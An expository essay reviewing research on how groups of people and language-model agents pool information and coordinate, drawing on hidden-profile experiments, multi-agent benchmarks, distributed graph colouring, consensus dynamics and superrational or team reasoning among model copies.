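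In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) proposed that discussion samples facts in this lopsided way and tested the idea on groups choosing a student president. Collins reports in *Group decision making* that groups whose members all had every fact chose the best candidate 83% of the time, while groups with the same facts split among their members rarely did. A later meta-analysis of 65 studies, summarized in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, found groups eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were split in a way that hid the best option. Larger groups talked longer but spent more of that time on facts everyone already knew.

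People also leave facts out because they have limited time and effort, and because they tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer (*Bringing Everyone to the Table*, 2025). Limited time and effort, at least, should matter less for language models, since an agent can copy everything it knows into one message.

### Language models on the same task

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a hidden-profile test in which groups of four agents discussed two options, in scenarios such as hiring, investing or buying property, and then voted. A group succeeded if most of its votes went to the better option. Over 400 episodes per model, groups using Claude Mythos 5 succeeded about 85% of the time, while groups using the other models succeeded 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the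 models could weigh the facts when they had them all.

A group that voted together on the result of one coin toss would choose the better option half the time. Four agents that each voted independently at random would produce a majority for the better option in 31% of episodes. Most of the models therefore did about as badly as random voters or worse, as one would expect if discussion usually failed to correct the misleading first impression.

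Anthropic concludes that results improve with a model's intelligence, although even teams of the best model fall well short of a single informed agent. An earlier paper, *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025), introduced HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. *Consilience* (2026) reports, however, that neither size nor general reasoning strength reliably predicted which of 15 models would pool their facts well. Perhaps only the newest models are strong enough for intelligence to make a visible difference, but this is a guess, because Anthropic tested only its own models.

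Hidden profiles are also designed to mislead. For some HiddenBench tasks, Li and colleagues asked a language model to write shared facts that pointed convincingly to the wrong answer. A score of 30% on such tasks measures how well a group does when its shared facts mislead it, but we can't infer from it how often that happens in ordinary work, where shared facts are usually a decent guide.

Transcripts can show whether agents kept their private facts to themselves or stated them and then gave in to the majority, which a vote count can't. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined transcripts of 3,211 failed debates among open-weight models. The debates were about ordinary questions in medicine, finance, coding and other fields, not hidden profiles. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of both failed and successful debates. But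 agents agreed too early in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones, and they stuck to a wrong framing of the question in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones.

Many of these failures began in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers. Raising the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and it made groups more likely to suppress a correct minority answer. In the hiring example, if the agents started by sharing their preferences, each would see four votes for Ben. That would look like strong evidence, even though all four votes rest on the same three facts. Agents that listed their facts before naming a preference would avoid this with almost no extra work.

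### When the lone witness is lying

Anthropic's second test shows the risk of having agents trust each other more, which is the obvious remedy if groups ignore facts that only one member knows. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't see. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision, and nobody told the listener that any scout might be unreliable. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so a lie would sooner or later contradict an honest report.

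Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules. The first averages all reports, including contradictory ones. The second drops a scout once its reports have contradicted those of two others. Newer models came closer to the second rule. Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy as the dishonest scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

Suppose an agent had a single setting for how much weight to give one source that disagrees with the rest. No value would be right for both cases. A higher setting would make the agent more likely to believe agent 1 about Ana's references, but also more likely to believe the lying scout about the road. A lower setting would protect it from the scout, but Ana would not get the job.

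An agent can judge a lone report better by checking whether it conflicts with other facts or only with the group's conclusion. The news about Ana's references conflicts with the group's conclusion but with none of its facts. The scout's lie conflicts with what other scouts observed on the same road. An agent that believed reports unless other facts contradicted them would solve both of Anthropic's tests, at least once the contradictions have appeared. Mythos 5 did best on both, so a model doesn't have to get worse at accepting true lone reports to get better at rejecting false ones.

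This rule fails when a source lies about something that only it can see. People then judge the source by its record or interests. Anthropic's examples are reputation in markets, peer review, and courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. Most agents have nothing comparable because they meet for one task and don't remember each other afterwards.

### Larger groups with more to calculate

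The groups so far had a handful of facts and two options. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, tested whether agents can compute an answer from data spread over many contexts. They wrote 30 tasks at three levels, according to how much the agents need to communicate:

- In aggregation tasks, each agent works on its own data and the group merges the results, for example to find the largest number.
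- In mesh tasks, each agent depends mainly on its neighbors, for example when the group computes a running total along a list.
- In global shuffle tasks, any agent's data may affect any part of the answer, for example when the group sorts a scattered list.

Groups had from 2 to 100 agents, each with an equal share of the data, and every agent had to submit the full answer. For comparison, a single agent received all the data. Liu and colleagues define

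relative coordination cost = 1 − SR(k agents) / SR(1 agent),

where SR is the success rate, the share of agents that submit the correct answer. If one agent succeeds 96.7% of the time and two agents together 82.0%, the cost is 1 − 82.0/96.7, or about 15%. The table gives the figures for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. The total amount of data grows with the size of the group, so the single agent also has a harder task on the right-hand side.

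| Level | One agent, data for 2 | Two agents | Loss | One agent, data for 50 | Fifty agents | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | 96.7% | 82.0% | 15% | 33.3% | 18.0% | 46% |
| Mesh | 90.0% | 62.0% | 31% | 30.0% | 6.0% | 80% |
| Global shuffle | 80.0% | 41.0% | 49% | 26.7% | 0.0% | 100% |

With data for 50 agents, the groups did worse than the single agent, which itself failed at least two-thirds of the time. Splitting the work should help most in cases like this, where there is too much data for one agent to handle well.

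Liu and colleagues conclude that agents gather the facts but fail to combine them. Part of their evidence is that DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88% on aggregation tasks when partly correct answers earned credit, but had a success rate of only 62%. But the partial score measures how close an answer is to the right one, not how many facts an agent has received. The message logs are better evidence. In 86 of the about 300 runs that Liu and colleagues classified, agents had received all the data and still made a mistake. One group, for example, submitted 619 when the answer was 620.

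But the most common failure, in 112 runs, was that agents answered before hearing from enough of the others. One agent in a group of 100 submitted its answer after contacting 28 agents. In 90 runs, members of the same group submitted different answers, and some runs had several of these problems at once. Contact between any two agents also became rarer in larger groups. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the average number of messages one agent sent to any other given agent fell from 2.8 in groups of two to 0.14 in groups of 100. So although combining facts was difficult, many groups never gathered all the facts they needed to combine.

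The agents did find sensible ways to organize themselves. When they had to find the largest number, they sent nearly all messages to one agent, which acted as a coordinator. But on global shuffle tasks, having such a leader lowered the success rate because the leader had too much to process. Files that all agents could read did not solve the problem, and each of the three models did better with either direct messages or broadcasts. All three models date from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher, but the results suggest that a shared record does not necessarily give every agent a full view.

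### Two agents with half a puzzle each

Giving one agent all the pieces without assembling them can test whether combining facts is hard in itself. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Collaboration Tax* with 32 kinds of puzzle and 11 models. They split each puzzle into two partial views, neither sufficient to solve it. They compared one agent that saw the complete puzzle, one agent that saw both partial views, and two copies of the model that saw one view each and could talk for up to 50 exchanges. Scores run from 0 to 1.

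| Type of puzzle | One agent, complete puzzle | One agent, both views | Two agents, one view each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as mazes | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Relational, such as family trees | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Constraints, such as scheduling | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

On average, pairs lost about 28% of the single agent's score. Having to assemble the views lowered one agent's score by less than 0.05 points. Between 80% and 86% of the loss appeared only when the views were in two separate contexts. This qualifies Liu and colleagues' diagnosis, at least for small groups, because models that can easily merge two views do much worse when they have to merge them in conversation. Merging 50 shares of a large data set may still be hard for a single model.

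The loss shrank as models got stronger. The weakest lost about half of their solo score, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored higher in pairs than alone on the constraint puzzles. Sun and colleagues trace most failures to four habits. Agents state things that neither view supports, don't ask for the information they lack, don't write down the combined picture, and accept an answer without recomputing it. In one maze, an agent drew a combined map with a wall in a certain cell, proposed a route through that cell, and ended the conversation in the same message. In another, two agents agreed on a single step to the right and declared the maze finished.

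Sun and colleagues then added four instructions to the prompt, one for each habit:

- Say where each number or position comes from.
- Ask the partner one specific question in the second message.
- Write out the combined facts before proposing an answer.
- Recompute the partner's answer before accepting it.

Together, the four instructions recovered about 38% of the loss, with a margin of error of 14 points. The instruction to recompute mattered most, since the other three recovered only about 10% without it. Conversations took fewer turns on average but contained about 43% more text, because the instructions made individual messages longer. The size of the gain is less certain than the 38% suggests, because the average rise is 0.079 points in the main results but only 0.037 in a comparison of conversation lengths over 31 of the 32 puzzles.

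*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on maze puzzles of six by six cells. In pairs, each agent saw about half the cells, and both had to agree on every move. Most models did clearly worse in pairs than alone. The agents often described the same maze in different ways. In one pair, an agent gave positions as row and column, and its partner read them as column and row. The start (1, 1) and the goal (5, 5) are the same either way, so the opening exchange did not reveal the mix-up. The agents then discussed a wall at (1, 2) while thinking of two different cells.

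Which model spoke first made a large difference. Two copies of OpenAI's o3 scored 0.88 and two copies of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.39. Mixed pairs scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. The stronger model tended to adopt the weaker one's vague style when it replied, but when it spoke first it defined the coordinates, listed every cell it could see and asked about the hidden ones.

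Davidson and colleagues let o3 write only the opening message and then replaced it with a weaker model. That one message raised the weaker pair's score substantially, although o3 had seen only half of the maze and couldn't have given away the solution. o3 helped less the longer the weaker agents had talked before it joined. Agreeing early on how to describe the problem seems to help more than bringing in a stronger model later.

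### What better reasoning can't supply

Stronger models lose less in all these tests except HiddenBench, so it is tempting to expect the failures to disappear as models improve. Some of them can't. As in the bit game, an agent can guarantee a valid action only if one action is valid in every state that fits what it sees. Heng states this condition as a theorem, which also explains why a model could only guess in the tests with a hidden event. Let x be a possible state of the world, Ω(x) what an agent observes in that state, and C(x) the set of actions that are valid in it. A decision rule that always picks a valid action exists if and only if, for every observation y,

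⋂ C(x) over all x with Ω(x) = y is not empty.

Heng calls the result the Observation-Aliasing Impossibility Theorem, where aliasing means that different states produce the same observation. The theorem follows because a rule picks one action for each observation, so a rule that is always right must pick an action that is valid in every state that produces the observation. Conversely, if those states share a valid action, a rule can pick it. The proof makes no assumption about how the rule picks an action, so it holds for any model, however intelligent.

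Agent 1 in the hiring example is in this position before the discussion. The documents it hasn't read might all favor Ana, or they might be neutral, in which case Ben is the better choice by three facts to two. Agent 1 can't tell these two states apart, and they require different decisions, so it can't guarantee the right one by reasoning alone. Once the other agents have reported their facts, it can tell the states apart. Heng notes that an agent's decision depends on what that agent has seen and been told, not on everything the group knows.

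The maze mix-up has the same structure on a smaller scale. A report of a wall at (1, 2) fits two states, one for each way of reading the coordinates. Heng shows that if k states look the same but each needs a different action, a message of b bits can raise the guaranteed success rate to at most 1/⌈k/2ᵇ⌉. With two states, one bit is enough to raise it from 1/2 to 1. o3's opening message included that bit, "row first".

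The theorem divides the failures according to where the deciding fact is when an agent has to act:

| Where the deciding fact is | Examples | Can better reasoning cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| In the context of the agent that decides | wrong sums from complete data; routes through a known wall; giving in to a majority despite a decisive fact | Yes |
| Only with another agent | private facts that nobody mentions; answers submitted too early; mixed-up coordinates | Only if it leads agents to ask or tell |
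| With no honest member of the group | the hidden event in Heng's tests; a lie about something only the liar can see | No, someone must supply a new observation |

Most of the avoidable losses are in the middle row. An agent can't deduce a fact that only its partner has, but it can often work out that something is missing. In a group of 100, an agent that has heard from 28 of the 99 others can calculate that 71 reports are outstanding. In Heng's tests, GPT-6 Sol's stated confidence fell from 100% to between 35% and 45% when the deciding event was hidden, so its confidence reflected the missing information. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse than guessing because, in 76 of 80 tasks, it assumed that the hidden event had changed nothing, which was always wrong. Agents that vote for Ben because of the shared facts make a similar assumption about the documents they haven't read. When messages pass only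 between neighbors, even an agent that knows what to ask may have to wait several rounds for the answer.

When nobody in the group has a needed fact, a new source of information helps but more discussion doesn't. Heng gave the model a tool that could look up the hidden event, and the model solved all 40 tasks. It solved 13 with a similar tool that returned only notes it could already see. Pitre and colleagues found a similar result in debates over questions that require several documents. Letting agents search for evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, while adding agents made no significant difference.

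The case of the lying scout moves from one row of the table to another during the test. At first, the listener can't tell a lying scout from an honest one, so even a perfect reasoner has to act on some false reports. After enough contradictions, the listener has the evidence in its context, and better reasoning helps.

Heng also describes a failure that the table leaves out, because every agent has the facts it needs for its own part. Suppose agents A and B must use the same file format, B and C must use the same format, and A and C must use different ones. Any two of these demands can be met, but not all three. Checking the agreements one pair at a time can't reveal the problem. Pairwise checks are enough when the overlaps between agents form a tree, as when every agent deals only with a coordinator that holds all the shared facts, but they can fail when the overlaps form a loop.

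Heng had agents match terms across several conference databases, with each agent seeing only two of them. A chain of matches that each look reasonable can still equate two different terms in one database, such as "author" and "author of a paper". This happened in 9 of 40 merges, and checks of single pairs caught none of the nine. A check of the whole network found all nine, but every agent involved then deleted its own match, so the group removed 47 matches to resolve them. A single agent that saw all the databases left no such conflicts.

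## Networks in which each agent sees only its neighbours

Agents in a small discussion group can all hear each other. In a large system, an agent usually deals with a few others, each of which deals with a few more. Graph coloring is a standard test of whether such a network can solve a shared problem. Each agent picks a color from a short list, and the group succeeds when no two linked agents have the same color. *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks* (Kearns, Suri and Montfort, 2006) compares this to booking rooms at a university. Each event is an agent, a link joins two events that overlap in time, and the colors are the rooms.

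Suppose four agents A, B, C and D stand in a row, each can be red or blue, and adjacent agents clash if they have the same color. A and B settle on red and blue, and D and C do the same, so the row is red, blue, blue, red. B and C clash, but neither gains by switching, because B would then clash with A, and C with D. A and D have no clash, so they see no reason to switch. Each pair avoided a clash between its own members, but their combined choices block the solution. In Varaiya's terms, the colors are person-by-person satisfactory but not optimal.

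### How far information can travel

Messages could help, but they take time to cross a network. If agents exchange messages with their neighbours in rounds, an agent can know what its neighbours knew at the start after one round, and only what lies within r steps after r rounds. Rozhoň (2024), in *Invitation to Local Algorithms*, shows that any procedure with r rounds is equivalent to a rule that determines an agent's choice from its surroundings out to r steps. This holds even if message length and computing power are unlimited, so a more intelligent model can't get around it.

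If a ring of 100 agents must alternate between two colors, there are only two solutions, because one agent's color fixes all the others, including that of the agent 50 steps away. The agents can solve this in 50 rounds, because by then each can have heard from all the others, and they can alternate colors starting from the agent with the lowest number.

The agents can't two-color the ring much faster. Slides from EPIT (2017), a spring school in theoretical computer science, prove that k − 2 rounds are too few for a ring of 2k agents, so a ring of 100 needs at least 49. Suppose a rule without random choices worked after 48 rounds, however the numbers 1 to 100 were arranged around the ring. Each agent would base its color on the numbers of 97 agents, itself and 48 on either side, and two neighbors would together see 98 numbers. In a ring of 99 agents, any two neighbors would still see 98 different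 numbers in a row, exactly as they would in some ring of 100, so the same rule would give them different colors. The rule would therefore color the whole ring of 99 correctly, which is impossible because two colors can't alternate around an odd ring.

A third color changes the result completely. Richard Cole and Uzi Vishkin found a fast method in 1986, which works if the agents agree on a direction around the ring:

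1. Each agent starts with its own number, in binary, as its color.
2. It compares its color with that of the next agent and finds the first position, counting from the right and starting at 0, where the two differ.
3. Its new color is twice that position plus its own digit there. For example, agent 44 (0101100) followed by agent 36 (0100100) finds a difference at position 3, where it has a 1, so its new color is 7.
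4. The agents repeat steps 2 and 3 until only six colors remain, numbered 0 to 5.
5. Agents with color 5 switch to whichever of 0, 1 and 2 neither neighbor has. In the next two rounds, agents with colors 4 and 3 do the same.

Two neighbours never get the same new colour, because they would need the same digit at the same position, and each agent picks a position where its digit differs from the next agent's. With 100 agents, the number of possible colours falls from 100 to 14, then 8, then 6, and three more rounds reduce it to three. The total is six rounds, and a billion agents would need only seven.

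Nathan Linial proved in *Locality in distributed graph algorithms* (1992) that the number of rounds can't stay constant as the ring grows. Any method without random choices needs at least ½ log\* n − 1 rounds, according to lecture slides from IRIF (2024), a Paris research institute. The term log\* n is roughly the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm, starting from n, before the result is tiny. It grows so slowly that a handful of rounds is enough for any ring anyone could build.

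The third color helps because one agent's choice no longer dictates that of another 50 steps away. Spare road capacity helped Roughgarden and Tardos's selfish drivers in a similar way. Agents can also get around the limit if someone who sees the whole ring numbers them in order before they start. Odd-numbered agents can then choose red and even-numbered ones blue without sending any messages.

### People on the same networks

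Kearns and colleagues had groups of 38 students color networks so that no two neighbors shared a color. Each student chose the color of one position and, in most games, saw only the neighbors' colors. The students couldn't talk, had five minutes per game, and could use only the minimum number of colors the network required. They solved 31 of 38 games. The first four networks below need two colors, the fifth needs three, and the last needs four. Average times count an unsolved game as 300 seconds.

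| Network | Average distance in steps | Average time | Games solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ring | 9.8 | 144 s | 5 of 6 |
| Ring with 5 shortcuts | 5.6 | 121 s | 7 of 7 |
| Ring with 20 shortcuts | 3.3 | 66 s | 6 of 6 |
| Ring with two highly connected leaders | 2.3 | 41 s | 7 of 7 |
| Network with hubs, fewer links | 2.6 | 220 s | 2 of 6 |
| Network with hubs, more links | 2.1 | 155 s | 4 of 6 |

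A shortcut gives two people one more neighbor to differ from, which makes their tasks harder. But the groups were faster with shortcuts, presumably because clashes had less far to travel before they could cancel out. Kearns and colleagues also tried a simple program that repeatedly picks an agent with a clash and gives it a free color, or a random one if none is free. This program did worse with shortcuts, needing 378 color changes on the plain ring and 8,265 on the ring with 20 shortcuts.

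In some games, the students could see the colors of the whole network. The full view sped up the games on rings, but all four groups that had it on a network with hubs failed. Perhaps the display overloaded them or distracted them from their own neighbors. A full view also doesn't make the problem easy, since coloring a network with the fewest possible colors is NP-hard even for one computer with the complete map.

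Many students said they had created clashes on purpose to break a deadlock, and the logs contain 181 cases in which someone gave up a clash-free color for a clashing one. In the row of four, A could do this by switching to blue, although the move would look like a mistake to A, who sees only B. B would then clash on both sides and switch to red, leaving the row blue, red, blue, red, with no clashes.

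Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, tested whether software could make such mistakes on people's behalf. They recruited 4,000 people for 230 games, each with a network of 20 positions, three colors and a five-minute limit. In most games, three simple bots replaced three people. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot chose the color with the fewest clashes, except that with a probability of 0%, 10% or 30% (the noise level) it picked one of the three colors at random. The bots sat at the positions with the most links, those with the fewest, or random ones. At 10% noise, a random pick changed a bot's color about once every 22 seconds on average.

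Groups without bots solved 20 of 30 games, with a median time of 232.4 seconds. With 10% noise and bots in the most connected positions, groups solved 17 of 20 games, and the median fell by 55.6% to 103.1 seconds. None of the other eight combinations of noise level and position differed significantly from the games without bots. Bots without noise reduced the number of clashes but made deadlocks last longer, while bots with 30% noise shortened deadlocks but caused more clashes overall.

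Only one of nine combinations worked, and its p-value of 0.015 would not be significant after a strict correction for nine comparisons, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. The improvement probably isn't a fluke, though, because a joint test found differences among the conditions, and another 340 people, who knew they were playing with bots, took about as long as those who didn't know. Shirado and Christakis also fixed the three best-connected positions to colors from a known solution, which did not help significantly more than the noisy bots did. A little randomness may therefore help a group as much as three members who know part of the answer.

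### Language models as the nodes

Language models can get stuck even on a small ring where each agent tries to choose a different colour from its neighbours. If all the agents start out red, each sees two red neighbours and switches to blue, and then they all switch back. Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LoopBench* on rings of 3, 5 and 11 agents with two colours. Because each ring has an odd number of agents, the best possible result is one pair of neighbours with the same colour. The agents couldn't send messages, but they saw their neighbours' past colours and could keep private notes.

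GPT-4.1 nano hardly improved on the starting position. OpenAI's o3 closed between 58% and 73% of the gap to the best result, averaged over 15 steps. It eventually wrote a rule in its notes that an agent with a clash should wait a turn in case its neighbours resolve it. Waiting helps only if some agents wait while others move, since agents that all wait equally long will still move together. A simple program in which every agent reconsidered its colour with 30% probability closed more of the gap than o3 did, between 75% and 83%, but o3 was less likely to spoil a good colouring. In a few extra trials, a GPT-5.1 agent proposed that the agent with the smallest number should switch, which is a standard technique in distributed computing. Parsaee and colleagues ran each main setting only five times.

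*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents on five tasks. Some networks had mostly local links and a few shortcuts, some had hubs, and some linked nearby points on a map. Agents exchanged messages with their neighbors for a fixed number of rounds and then answered. A group succeeded only if its answers together formed a correct solution. The table gives the share of successes for three of the ten models.

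| Task | What the agents must do | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | All choose the same value, 0 or 1 | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Leader election | Exactly one agent says it is the leader | 89% | 96% | 86% |
| Matching | Form pairs until no two linked agents are both single | 75% | 55% | 12% |
| Vertex cover | Pick coordinators so that every link touches one, with none to spare | 73% | 40% | 22% |
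| Coloring | Choose a different color from every neighbor | 62% | 58% | 5% |

In theory, consensus and leader election should be harder than coloring, because information has to cross the whole network. Coloring should need only a few rounds here, because the groups had one more color than the largest number of neighbors any agent had, so an agent always had a free color whatever its neighbors chose. But coloring was harder for the models. Agents that all favor the same value by default reach consensus without real coordination, whereas coloring requires linked agents to choose different colors at the same time.

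In the transcripts, the agents seemed to struggle most with agreeing on a method. Some groups agreed on one too late to carry it out. In others, agents adopted their own methods without telling their neighbors. Agents also tended to believe what neighbors told them, including mistakes about the shape of the network, though they sometimes noticed a clash between two other agents and helped fix it.

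Gemini 2.0 Flash was the only model tested in groups of 20 to 100 agents. Its success rate fell steadily as groups grew and was close to zero on all five tasks at 100 agents. The limit on how far information travels doesn't explain the decline, because the groups had 2D + 1 rounds, where D is the largest distance between any two agents, which is enough for a message to cross the network and a reply to come back. After D rounds, every agent could have had a complete map of the network, and all could have applied the same rule to it.

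The strict scoring explains at least some of the fall. If every agent made the right choice with an independent probability of 97%, a group of 16 would succeed 61% of the time and a group of 100 only 5% of the time, even though the individual agents were equally reliable. A success rate near zero could mean that a large group fails completely or that it makes three or four mistakes. The difference matters a lot for a shared schedule, where a few clashes are easy to repair. In SILO-BENCH, agents in large groups also stopped hearing from most of the others, so strict scoring and poor communication probably both lower the success rates of real groups.

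If agents struggle to choose a method, giving them one should help. Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, using groups of 16 agents on coloring, matching and vertex cover. They gave the agents parts of a known algorithm, ranging from descriptions of individual steps to the full pseudocode (a program outlined in near-ordinary language). With Gemini 2.5 Flash, pseudocode for the individual steps reduced the typical coloring error from two or three clashing links to fewer than one. When the groups had only three colors, which required coordination across the whole network, the error fell from about three clashing links to two.

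More instructions didn't always help. Giving Gemini the full pseudocode made its matchings clearly worse than giving it no instructions, even though an ordinary program running the same algorithm solved every matching task. Instructions made little difference to Qwen, a small model from 2024. Designers who already know the right algorithm would therefore do better to run it as code and use language models only for the parts of the job that can't be specified in advance. Newer models may need less help. In AgentsNet, overall scores ranged from 26% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 80% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

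### Agreement among a thousand agents

People find it hard to agree across a network even when they can talk. In *Does communication help people coordinate?*, groups of 20 tried to settle on a common choice. Messages to neighbours made no difference to their success, but messages to the whole group helped significantly.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied groups of language models in which each agent could see all the others' current choices. Half the agents in a group began with one meaningless label and half with another. The researchers repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it the others' choices, and asked which label it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, and nobody told them to agree. With 50 agents, groups of GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus became unanimous in all 20 runs, after at most about ten choices per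 agent, while groups of GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

Nearly all the models followed one formula. Let m be the share of agents that support the first option minus the share that support the second. An agent then chooses the first option with probability

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1],

where β, the "majority force", measures how strongly the model follows the majority. Suppose 60% of a group support the first option, so that m = 0.2. With β = 1, an agent joins them with probability 60%, which merely reproduces the current split. With β = 3, the probability is 77%, so the majority grows.

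Even when nearly all agents agree, each one still picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β), where β is the strength of the majority force. A group of N agents therefore has about N · e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. This number falls below one when β exceeds ½ ln N, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Larger groups need a higher β, but for most models β falls as the list of choices gets longer. Beyond a critical group size, β is lower than the group needs, and the expected time to reach unanimity grows exponentially.

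De Marzo and colleagues put this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. Direct evidence on very large groups is limited, since they timed GPT-4 Turbo only once with 1,000 agents. They compare these figures with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 relationships. But reading a list of 999 choices is very different from maintaining a relationship, and Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that people also coordinate through language, institutions and shared goals.

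Both options in this experiment were also equally good, so the agents had nothing to achieve except agreement. In a coloring task, unanimity would be the worst possible result, since every link would clash. Even when one option is better, the formula depends only on how many agents support it. If 60% of a large group start out with the worse option and β is 3, the group will almost certainly move further towards it, just as the four agents in the hiring example would all vote for Ben. Real agents might weigh good evidence against the majority, but De Marzo and colleagues gave their agents no such evidence.

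Options in real decisions also have meaningful names. When De Marzo and colleagues called the two options "yes" and "no", the models were strongly biased toward "yes". Randomly swapping the names before each choice removed the milder bias between two arbitrary letters, but not the bias toward "yes".

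## Copies of one model in coordination games

The agents in De Marzo and colleagues' groups reached agreement by reading each other's choices. Copies of one model may not need to see each other's choices, because each copy can predict the others by working out what it would do in their place. If that works, a team of copies has a joint plan without the negotiation that other teams need.

### The case for copies

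An early version of this idea concerned human minds. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines software that reproduces a person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. An employer could test an emulation's motives thoroughly, save it once it passed, and run any number of copies that all start with the same values. Experience might change those values, so the copies would agree to run only briefly before fresh copies of the saved version replaced them. Shulman uses the word "superorganism" for a group whose members accept such sacrifices for a shared aim.

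He argues that a superorganism could solve cooperation problems that other groups need laws to solve. If a very skilled emulation copied itself without limit, the copies would compete until their wages barely paid for their computers. Copies with shared, stable values could limit their own copying. Two hostile states could police a treaty with joint inspection teams, in which each side had its own loyal copies. Regular resets would erase any secrets the inspectors had seen.

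In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) applies similar reasoning to a company whose workers and managers are all AI systems. A human chief executive sees filtered reports, while a central AI could learn from everything its copies had seen and done. The copies could exchange internal representations instead of words, so Patel expects almost no miscommunication. He also expects no principal-agent problem inside the firm, meaning no employee would pursue aims other than the firm's. He is only "25% sure" that this roughly describes such firms. Even if it does, he thinks a firm would need profits and losses as an outside check on its plans, and its shareholders would understand even less of what its managers know than shareholders do now.

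Today's agents have part of this already, since all copies of a model start from the same weights, the numbers that training produced. But copies with different contexts still have different facts. Copying the context too would fix that, but every copy would then have to process everything, which removes much of the benefit of dividing the work. Identical weights also don't guarantee identical goals, since two copies bargaining for a buyer and a seller have opposite instructions. Copies have their most distinctive advantage when agents have the facts and a common interest but can't tell what the others will do.

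### Predicting others by looking inward

Douglas Hofstadter explored this in a 1983 magazine column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985). He used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get $3 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two players who follow this reasoning get $1 each when they could have had $3.

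Hofstadter argued that players who know they are equally rational should cooperate. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13, although neither influences the other. If the dilemma also has a rational answer, all rational players will reach it, so they will all cooperate or all defect. They are better off if they all cooperate, so cooperating is the rational choice. Hofstadter calls people who reason this way "superrational".

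Hofstadter tested the idea on twenty friends. Each sent in a single choice, which was played against the choices of all nineteen others. Each would have received $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Five of the first seven answers he describes were to defect, and one of the two cooperators had flipped a coin. Copies of a model with the same prompt fit Hofstadter's assumption that players reason alike much better than his friends did, because friends differ in many ways.

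One of the friends, Sidney Nagel, lost sleep over the problem and defected anyway. He reasoned that his choice would not affect anybody else's, so he could treat the other choices as fixed, and then defecting would give him the best result. This reasoning follows causal decision theory, which judges an action by its effects.

Hofstadter replies that his argument requires only that the players be similar, not that they influence each other. One player's choice is evidence about the others' choices, just as the schoolgirl's 39 is evidence about what the schoolboy will get. Suppose an agent believes there is a probability q that the other player will make the same choice it does. It then expects 3q dollars from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q dollars from defecting. Cooperating looks better when q exceeds 5/7, or about 71%, and for two copies q could be close to 1.

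A causal decision theorist can accept all these numbers and still defect. On this view, the agent's cooperation is only evidence that the other player will cooperate, and the calculation wrongly treats it as a cause. A higher q doesn't resolve the disagreement, which is about what makes a choice rational, not how similar the players are.

The dispute matters less to the agents' developer. A developer who picks one model and one prompt for both players causes both choices, so even causal decision theory recommends picking a model that cooperates with its copies, if outsiders can't pose as copies and exploit it. In a team problem, no agent can gain at a teammate's expense.

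### Thinking as a team

Standard game theory can fail to single out a best choice even when agents have identical interests. Gold's *Team Reasoning* describes the game Hi-Lo, in which two players each say "high" or "low". They get 2 each if both say "high", 1 each if both say "low", and nothing otherwise. The file format game has the same structure. "High" seems obviously right, but in standard game theory it is the better choice only for a player who expects the other to say it, and the theory gives neither player a reason to expect that.

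Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden independently proposed that people solve such games by team reasoning. A team reasoner asks what "we" want to achieve, finds the best combination of actions for the group, and does its own part, rather than asking what to do given what the others will do. Two team reasoners both say "high" in Hi-Lo. In the prisoner's dilemma, they both cooperate if they see mutual cooperation as the best result for the team.

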